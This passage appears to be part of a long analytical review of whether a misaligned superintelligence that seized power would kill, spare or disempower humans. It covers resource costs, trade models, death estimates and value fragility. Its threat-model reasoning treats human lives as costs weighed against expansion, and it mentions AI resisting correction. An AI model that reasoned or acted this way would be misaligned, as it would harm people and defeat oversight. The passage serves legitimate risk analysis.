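Leaving people alive would require more than giving up some sunlight. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm also takes some effort. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does. One at half the Earth's distance would orbit the Sun in about 129 days, so a gap in the swarm would soon drift out of line with the Earth. The AI would have to keep opening new gaps and send the swarm's waste heat away from the Earth.

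Delay probably matters more. The AI would start on Earth, so protecting the planet would mean building more slowly at first. Meanwhile, the expansion of the universe would carry galaxies out of reach. The most distant places a probe could ever reach are about 16 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year each year. A year's delay would therefore lose about one part in five billion of the reachable volume, and a month's delay about one part in 60 billion. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from an AI takeover, expects that keeping people alive would slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

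Even so, an AI with no concern for people would have no reason to accept the delay. It might also want to stop them from building a rival. Nate Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than protecting everything the AI builds from whatever they create next.

Paul Christiano disagrees about how much this matters, because he thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could make people harmless with much less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems right for an AI that has already won, because it could post several AI guards over every person. But guarding people would use resources indefinitely, while killing them would use resources only once, and an AI that gave lives no weight would choose whichever used less. People would be a much more serious threat before the AI had won.

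### Could people pay their way?

Another hope is that people could earn their sunlight by trading with the AI. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained why trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
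|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Sylvania takes 2.5 times as long as Freedonia to make buns but only 1.7 times as long to make hot dogs. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and trades 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, both countries get what they want with less work.

Trade does bring a gain, but only compared with having no contact at all. One participant in *Comparative advantage and AI*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, notes that the theorem assumes each side has the option of being left alone. Freedonia saves an hour by trading with Sylvania, but it might do better still by taking Sylvania's land and making its own hot dogs there.

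*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have some protection, but does not make unprotected people any safer. It adds that this is less of a problem between countries because most of a country's value is in its population and infrastructure, which an invader would have to spend time and effort rebuilding. An AI that could replace both would lose less by destroying them.

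Even if the AI respected property and paid for everything, people might earn too little to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that comparative advantage is consistent with any wage, however low. Comparative advantage guarantees that people could find something worth doing, but their wages might not buy food if machines could make better use of the land that grows it.

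People could face stiff competition from machines for land. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area would produce roughly 80 kilowatts, assuming average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre and 20% efficiency. Even a quarter of the land would yield 20 kilowatts, about a thousand times the power a human brain uses. If land went to the highest bidder, people could afford their food only if their work was worth more than what machines could do with that electricity.

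Wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100, according to a guess in Epoch AI's article. The article doesn't predict starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. But dividends and welfare depend on someone enforcing people's claims, and people who had lost control to an indifferent system could no longer enforce them.

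Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. In his model of an economy where computers can do all the work, an employer will pay a worker up to what it would cost to do the same job with computing power. Wages stay positive and are on average higher than today's, although labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit, and his model doesn't treat land as a separate scarce resource. If machines and farms compete for the same land, Epoch AI's assumption seems closer to the situation in premise 5. Restrepo also assumes that workers sell their labour in a competitive market, where nobody can simply take what they have.

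People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) disputes the usual explanation, that humans are so powerful that ants have nothing they need or couldn't just take, and lists 19 useful things ants could do for people if the two could communicate. A participant in the 2025 discussion similarly argues that giving mosquitoes stored animal blood would probably be cheaper than exterminating them, but that people don't offer it because mosquitoes can't agree to the deal. On this view, trade fails because the two sides can't coordinate, whereas people and an AI could at least talk.

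This is a good objection to the claim that the strong never trade with the weak, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which could build something better than a person for any job it wanted done. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to turn people's atoms into better trading partners. Horses could follow human instructions quite well, but their numbers still fell sharply once people had cars. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them.

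### Thompson's model of a predatory AI

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson thinks a superintelligence would usually stop short of taking everything, even if it cares nothing for people, wants resources and is too strong for them to punish. He borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' prosperity, because people with nothing left have no reason to produce anything the ruler could take next year.

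In the model, people produce zinc and the AI decides each year how much to take. It needs four quantities:

- *S* is what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything.
- *T* is what it gets every year if it takes only a tax, and leaves people enough to make further work worthwhile.
- *s* is the smaller amount it gets in each later year after taking everything.
- *δ* measures its patience. It is the present value of one unit of zinc that will arrive next year, and lies between 0 and 1.

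Taxing forever is worth *T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *δ*). Taking everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Taxing is at least as good if:

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5. The threshold is then 70/95, or about 0.74. An AI with a *δ* of 0.9 values taxation at 300 and taking everything at 145, so it taxes. With a *δ* of 0.5, it values them at 60 and 105, so it takes everything. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving an AI only short-term goals to make it safer could encourage it to plunder.

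But *s* applies only if people still make the zinc. An AI that had seized the mines and power stations might run them with machines instead. Let *R* be what it would get each year that way. If the machines cost nothing, *R* replaces *s* in the formula.

| Yearly output without people (*R*) | Patience needed for the AI to prefer taxing |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | no value below 1 is enough |

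Once machines produce as much as the tax brings in, no amount of patience on the AI's part protects people. If the machines are expensive, its patience can even work against people. For example, if the AI has to spend 500 to build machines that then yield 40 a year, it would keep taxing people at a *δ* of 0.9, because the machines would take too long to pay for themselves. Above a *δ* of about 0.98, it gets rid of people. At 0.99, taxing them is worth 3,000 and replacing them is worth 3,560.

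How soon this would happen depends on how fast machine industry grows. Binder estimated that an economy run entirely by AI and robots could double roughly every year. At that rate, output without people would rise from 5 to 40 in three years.

Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. A superintelligence might find it wasteful to think about zinc when it could be working on interstellar engineering, so it would leave the mining to people. But the AI could instead leave the mining to much simpler machines, so the relevant comparison is between those machines and the people whose land and energy they would use.

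He also considers several rival AIs. If people can move between the AIs' territories, each AI has a reason to take less so that people stay. The condition has the same form as before and fails in the same way if the AIs would rather have the territory empty. In his bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, so a fairly patient AI will pay them in advance to produce more. If it would get 25 from the trade and 20 from ignoring them, it pays as long as it values next period's zinc at least 0.8 times as much as today's.

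That is an ingenious way to bargain with an AI that needs people's work, but it does nothing for people who merely live on something the AI wants. Thompson suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient AI to do less damage, and that they would be more eager to find the money if the damage were worse. But they would need to offer something that the AI valued and couldn't take for itself.

The model therefore seems most useful for the years when an AI still depends on people to maintain power lines and run chip factories. During that time, the AI would have good reason to keep most of them alive and working. Thompson acknowledges that this would be compatible with slavery.

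### Would a very slight concern be enough?

Christiano thinks all of this focuses on the wrong thing. He estimates that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a faint preference about whether people lived or died would outweigh the gain. Premise 2 requires the AI to give human welfare no weight at all, and he doubts that a real mind would be completely indifferent.

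He points out that a trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. Humanity spends far more than that on the environment, on avoiding harm to strangers and on respecting gods that most of the people paying don't believe in. People are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thinks they would use well over a millionth of their resources to satisfy the wishes of weaker creatures. Training might give AI a similar concern, because developers train their models on human writing and reward them for treating people well. Hardly anything in training would select against a concern that took so few resources to act on.

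Christiano also argues that an AI with messy preferences is more likely to have some concern for people. Suppose it had a thousand independent minor preferences, each with a one in a thousand chance of being a wish to spare existing people. There would be a 63% chance that at least one was such a wish. Yudkowsky uses the same form of argument when he says that an AI with a hundred stray goals would always have one that more energy would serve, so anyone persuaded by his argument should take Christiano's seriously too.

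Soares has two answers. One is that he set out to explain why a truly indifferent AI would kill people, and an AI that cares slightly isn't indifferent. This is correct, and it means Christiano is mostly rejecting premise 2 rather than premise 5.

Soares's other answer is that an AI could care slightly about weaker creatures in a great many ways, few of which he thinks would leave people alive and well. It might grant people's wishes so literally that most people ruined themselves. It might care about something that resembled humanity and prefer an improved version to the original. Soares says that if he were given $5 to satisfy the wishes of all the fish in the world, he might do it, but he would rather spend the money on helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Someone willing to spend a little on a goal will still look for a similar goal they would rather spend it on.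 He concludes that getting an AI to care a tiny amount in the right way is almost as hard as giving it good goals in general.

Christiano replied that a helper with ordinary good sense would ask the creatures it was trying to help, and would try another plan if they objected that the first amounted to murder. He didn't think it would need a perfect theory of what people want to avoid killing them. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people around and alter them to suit itself. He was also unsure whether his confidence in the darker view was above 90%.

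Christiano seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow question of survival, because nobody knows enough about the preferences of future AI systems to be nearly certain that they would have no concern for people at all. But he admits that evolution shaped human kindness while people were not very clever and then largely stopped, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. If kindness were often a handicap in that training, it might eventually disappear.

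A billionth of the resources an AI could acquire is still an enormous amount, so the fraction alone doesn't show whether the AI would give it up. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and values what it could do with a star at 1,000. Killing everyone would then be as bad as losing eight million stars, and the commenter expects such an AI to slow down and spare people. But if about 4 × 10^20 stars are within reach, a year's delay loses roughly 70 billion of them, or eight million every hour, so the AI would accept a delay of only about an hour. Slight concern would therefore save people only if the AI were willing to give up some share of whatever it had, as people do when they give to charity, or found a way to spare them that barely delayed its expansion.

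An AI might be able to keep people alive with fewer resources than it would need to preserve the Earth. Greenblatt says that an AI with only a very small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the scans as software. He thinks this last option could take about a trillionth of its resources or less, compared with under a billionth for preserving the Earth.

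Competition could also make it risky for an AI to protect people. Suppose two equally large AI economies each double every month. If one stops growing for a month to protect people, it ends up half the size of its rival. The delay would barely reduce their combined resources in the long run, but the one that paused might lose everything. Christiano thinks a conflict like this is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. In Thompson's model, rivalry between AIs gives people somewhere to flee, whereas here it discourages the AIs from pausing to protect them. The second effect seems more likely if the AIs want resources more than they want human workers.

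### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if someone else offered it something in return. Greenblatt suggests that aliens might make such an offer if the AI met them later. He also includes acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do something the other wants because each has worked out that the other would reciprocate. Humans who had controlled their own AI in another branch of the universe might trade with the AI this way.

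Soares and Yudkowsky accept that an AI might store people's brain scans in case aliens wanted to buy them. Soares thinks the aliens would have countless other things to spend their money on, and he counts being killed and later restored in an alien zoo as death. The commenter who compared deaths with stars adds that the aliens would have to care about humans in particular, rather than be equally content with a trillion happy creatures of some other kind. Nobody has observed such aliens, so these arguments can't support much confidence either way.

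### Estimates of how many would die

Greenblatt thinks that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction, meaning that no humans are left within 300 years. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power by some means other than deals with people that the AIs largely honour. He counts some fates as death that others might not, such as an AI rewriting someone's personality without consent.

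He starts with an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. There is then about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs were racing each other, were very impatient or never got round to it. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and suffices. He adds a small allowance for AIs that care a good deal more than slightly, which he thinks has perhaps a 30% chance, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. His estimates for the separate causes of death are:

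| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths short of extinction |
|---|---:|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | a further 10% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| AIs that actively want people dead | 4% | a further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry has not caused extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die on average, including any extinction |

Together these come to roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average across all cases is about half of all people.

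Greenblatt's result depends heavily on the 85% chance that the AIs would have some motive to spare people. The commenter who wrote about aliens gives only a 10% to 15% chance that AIs would care even a little. Using that figure instead would raise the chance of extinction from industrial expansion alone from 15% to more than 80%, unless the AIs had no wish to expand.

Levin, responding to Greenblatt, expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. His overall forecast, which includes futures with no takeover, gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and cases where the AI keeps a tiny number of people alive, as if in a zoo. If a takeover means any outcome in which at least 1% of people die, and the outcomes in the 8% group kill half of people on average, the expected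 share of deaths is (29 + 4)/37, or about 89%.

Levin thinks that almost everyone would survive or almost everyone would die, with few outcomes in between, because people would fight back. If an AI were about to boil the oceans, they would either defeat it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Their defences would also tend to collapse all at once. Hospitals and factories keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. He compares this to airliner crashes, most of which kill nobody, while roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

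This is a reasonable account of an open war, but people might not realise they were in one. An AI that had made itself useful and gained control before anyone objected would face much less resistance. Disasters that kill many people but not everyone are also not especially rare, since the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. Levin could answer that a plague has no intentions, and that a superintelligence able to kill half of humanity could probably kill the rest if it wanted to.

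He also doubts that the AI would decide as rationally as Greenblatt assumes. When current systems defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona, and a superintelligence that did the same might kill people even if this greatly harmed its own interests. In that case, it would not matter that sparing them would take few resources.

These percentages are judgments rather than measurements. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and Levin calls the subject highly speculative. Neither thinks that moving from one estimate to the other should change what most people do about the risk. Both are also considering different AIs from the one in the original argument. Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone would die if an AI gave people no weight at all, had no further use for them and expected no one to reward it for keeping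 them alive.

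## What human value would be destroyed?

A takeover by a misaligned superintelligence could kill people now alive, end humanity's control over its future, and prevent whatever good that future would have held, including later generations and perhaps kinds of good that nobody has thought of yet. Estimates of how many people would die, such as Greenblatt's average of about half, cover only the first of these losses.

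| What the AI does | Lives of people now alive | Human control | Good the future could have held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone and makes paperclips | lost | lost | lost |
| Leaves people the Earth and makes paperclips everywhere else | kept | lost | nearly all lost |
| Leaves people the Earth and builds a flourishing civilisation of its own | kept | lost | perhaps mostly kept |
| Kills everyone and builds a flourishing civilisation of its own | lost | lost | perhaps mostly kept |

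The second row describes disempowerment under an AI with worthless goals. The survivors might live long and comfortable lives, but they couldn't settle another star or stop the AI from changing its mind about them. They would have one of the roughly 4 × 10^20 stars within reach. Bostrom's definition of existential risk in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) includes this outcome, because it covers anything that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

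### Why value might be fragile

The third loss would be small if a future run by AI turned out well anyway. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that it almost certainly wouldn't, because a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail.

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks our dislike of repetition. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. A second mind values the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it feels that it has helped a friend without ever helping anyone. A third values everything people do except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible. He claims that any one of several omissions would ruin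 the future, though not that every omission would.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind would not need boredom to find good methods. It would explore only as much as was efficient, then stick with the best method it had found. Simple mathematical models support him. Suppose a machine repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options with unknown rewards. Under the best strategies, the number of times it tries inferior options grows only with the logarithm of the total number of choices. If that total rises from a thousand to a trillion, exploration rises about fourfold. The real universe offers far more options than these models do, but the machine would still seek novelty only when it served its goals.

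The example is less convincing to someone who thinks pleasure is the only good, because they might consider the best possible experience repeated forever an excellent future. So whether value is fragile depends partly on what is valuable and how different goods combine.

### Do goods add or multiply?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose goal leaves out some of the things a person cares about. Everything the person cares about competes for limited resources, and the robot keeps moving resources away from the omitted things because they contribute nothing to its goal. If it reaches a stable state, each omitted thing is at its lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off if an omitted thing can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't keep making up for the loss.

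"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's well-being. The result's value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises the sum of only the first two will raise each of them to about 7.1. If the other two can't fall below zero, the total is about 14.1, so 71% of the value survives. By the same arithmetic, a system that left out one of a hundred such quantities would preserve 99.5% of the value.

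But if the designers multiplied the quantities instead of adding them, a single omitted good at zero would make the total zero. Yudkowsky seems to think about consciousness and novelty this way. That is plausible for consciousness, because discoveries and friendships seem to matter much less, if at all, when nobody experiences them. Music and humour seem more like goods that add to the rest, so a future without humour would be worse but might still be very good.

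An AI's goal can also include everything people value and still go wrong, because it gives those things the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. If it weights them wrongly, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

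Cross and colleagues also prove a more general result about tests that compare an AI's ratings with people's across a sample of situations. In their continuous model, however little disagreement such a test allows, some goal will pass it and still lead a powerful enough optimiser to the outcome people like least. This goal agrees with people's values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst possible state. They acknowledge that the spike is unnatural, and they do not show that training is likely to produce such a goal.

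A stricter test, which limits how far an AI and people can disagree about any outcome, would rule these goals out. Suppose both rate outcomes from 0 to 1, and their ratings never differ by more than 0.05. The outcome the AI rates highest can then be at most 0.1 worse, by people's ratings, than the best one available. According to *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a plainer account of the same research, such a limit would help, but it is doubtful that anyone could enforce it everywhere.

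Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a different remedy. In their model, people can become better off by revising the robot's goal at regular intervals, even if the original goal was incomplete. But this works only if the robot accepts correction, and under premises 3 and 4, it would not.

An indifferent optimiser's goal leaves out everything people care about, not just one good, so the original argument doesn't depend on value being fragile. Fragility is a bigger problem for people who hope training will get an AI's goals mostly right.

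### Could good things appear by accident?

Yudkowsky thinks valuable things exist because something that values them works to create them. *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that if whatever takes over the universe doesn't want happiness for its own sake, the universe probably won't end up a happy place.

Evolution seems to be a counterexample. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, whether or not they led to love or music, yet it produced beings who have both. Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had therefore been terribly lucky. Yudkowsky replied that people judge the results of evolution by values that evolution gave them, so it is no surprise that they approve.

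This answer works well for music but less well for pleasure, which other animals also seem to feel. Evolution presumably produced pleasure because it helped guide behaviour, and an AI might build workers that feel something for the same reason. But pain guides behaviour too. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), jonleighton and david-veldran argue that misaligned AI could cause suffering on a large scale, and a future full of suffering would be worse than an empty one.

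Christiano doubts that an AI would create much value by accident. If it wants something that happens to be conscious, he says, nobody is trying to make those experiences good, so they would probably be worth little compared with what was possible. That seems right about the share of possible value, but it doesn't establish whether the total would be positive, zero or negative.

### How much could the future hold?

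Bostrom tried to estimate how many lives the universe could support. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed that it has about 10^13 stars. He then assumed that advanced computers could get 10^42 operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. Dividing the total computing power by the amount each mind needs gives:

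10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

The supercluster could therefore run about 10^38 minds at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling it loses 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 every second.

These minds would be software, and some people doubt that software can be conscious. Bostrom therefore made a second estimate for biological people, assuming 10 billion around each star. This gives 10^23 people alive at a time and a loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives per second.

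The figures depend on engineering that nobody has done, though Bostrom says it matters only that they are huge. The moral assumptions are harder to avoid. He assumes that the lives would be worth living, that a good life counts for as much when many others exist, and that a life in the distant future counts for as much as one today. He thinks the last two assumptions can be relaxed somewhat without changing the conclusion.

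Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed for anyone who wants as many good lives as possible, even though the size of the loss from delay seems to favour rapid progress. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use them for a billion years, raising the chance of that future by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of delay. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now usually use the term for the good lost when expansion fails or goes wrong, and seldom for the good lost through delay. A paperclip maximiser would waste nearly everything in this sense even if it expanded without delay.

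An AI whose values partly overlapped with people's might waste less. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* suggests that developers might still be able to give AI systems values closer to their own even if the systems didn't obey them. If an AI used a thousandth of the supercluster for things people value, that would be ten billion stars, enough for 10^20 biological people at Bostrom's density. If every life counts equally, 99.9% of the value would still be lost. But most of the possible gain would survive if each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount of good, because going from 10^10 people to 10^20 is ten of the thirteen tenfold steps to 10^23.

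This assumes that the AI divides its resources between its own goals and people's. If it instead pursued a distorted version of people's goals everywhere, the result would depend on whether the distortion affected something essential.

### Might the AI's own future be worth having?

An AI could also create something valuable for itself. Christiano has asked when an unaligned AI would still be a good successor to humanity. He separates the question of whether the AI wants things that people would consider good from the question of whether it can suffer or otherwise matter morally. He thinks the first question is more important in the long run. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* discusses his essay and notes that he would still prefer an aligned AI.

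In one thought experiment, people simulate a planet like Earth until its inhabitants develop a civilisation, then decide whether to give them control of the real world. People can first test whether the inhabitants are decent, for example by checking whether they would do the same for another civilisation. If they are decent, people have a reason to hand over control even if the inhabitants don't share their tastes. But this reason depends on knowing a good deal about the successor beforehand, and a takeover gives people no chance to choose.

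Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) argues that people dismiss futures shaped by unaligned AIs because they picture such an AI as a paperclip maximiser. Barnett thinks unaligned AIs might well be conscious, and he sees no clear reason to expect them to create fewer conscious beings than aligned AIs would. His criticism of the stereotype seems fair, since an AI trained on human writing might want something much richer than paperclips. But if nobody knows what it would want, that is also a reason not to count on it wanting anything good.

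Soares agrees that the future needn't be human. He would be delighted by a universe of strange minds having fun in ways he couldn't understand. But he argues that this wish is itself a human value, and an AI won't have it unless something puts it there. He imagines humans meeting a horde of aliens who want to kill them and lay eggs in their corpses. The humans ask whether conscious beings naturally respect one another, and the aliens reply that only humans think so. In another story, an AI fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that never repeat and have no audience. Their complexity alone doesn't make them worth anything.

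Soares's stories refute the idea that intelligence or complexity guarantees a good future. They don't show that a trained AI would lack even the slight concern for others that Christiano thinks likely, and Christiano objected to the second story for that reason. He also described a more careful version of the opposing view. Earlier generations had to accept that their descendants' values would change, and people today have benefited from this. People in the AIs' position wouldn't want their makers to keep them as slaves forever.

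Hanson defends a view of this kind in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), where he says people must free their artificial descendants to choose what they will become. Bradley and Saad raise a related concern in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). They think acceptable AI development has to avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. So human control has a moral downside if the AIs under control can be wronged.

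*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, since humans succeeded earlier forms of life. The same page notes that most people don't want a superintelligence to kill them or their families. *Why I am not a successionist* defends that reaction. It rejects killing one's relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, but allows that gradual change could be acceptable if each generation endorsed it. This is a strong reply to Sutton, because even if a successor would be better, that doesn't justify killing the people already here.

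### What if only existing people count?

Some philosophers reject the large numbers that come from counting people who might never be born. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and nobody loses anything by never being born. Bostrom calculated that, on this view, each of the six billion people alive in 2003 would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. He called this a large disaster, but one roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease.

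This view can also make speed more attractive. Bostrom argued that if technology advanced quickly enough, some people now alive might survive to enjoy enormously long and rich lives. Suppose, generously, that a well-behaved superintelligence would end death from disease and old age as soon as it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. Waiting a year would then save more of today's people than it lost only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 16 months, compared with Bostrom's ten million years when all future lives count.

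Even at that rate, a person-affecting view does not support building an AI that would probably kill everyone. The deaths of eight billion people would be a catastrophe whether or not we count future generations. Nearly everyone in this debate also agrees that a universe of paperclips with nobody to enjoy it would be a terrible waste, though people who count only existing lives would object mainly to the killing. Most of those who welcome AI successors doubt that such a universe is realistic.

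How bad disempowerment would be depends heavily on whether future lives count. If they count fully and the AI creates nothing of value, confining people to one planet is almost as bad as extinction. If only existing people count, confinement might be acceptable as long as they lived well, and some might even prefer it to their current lives.
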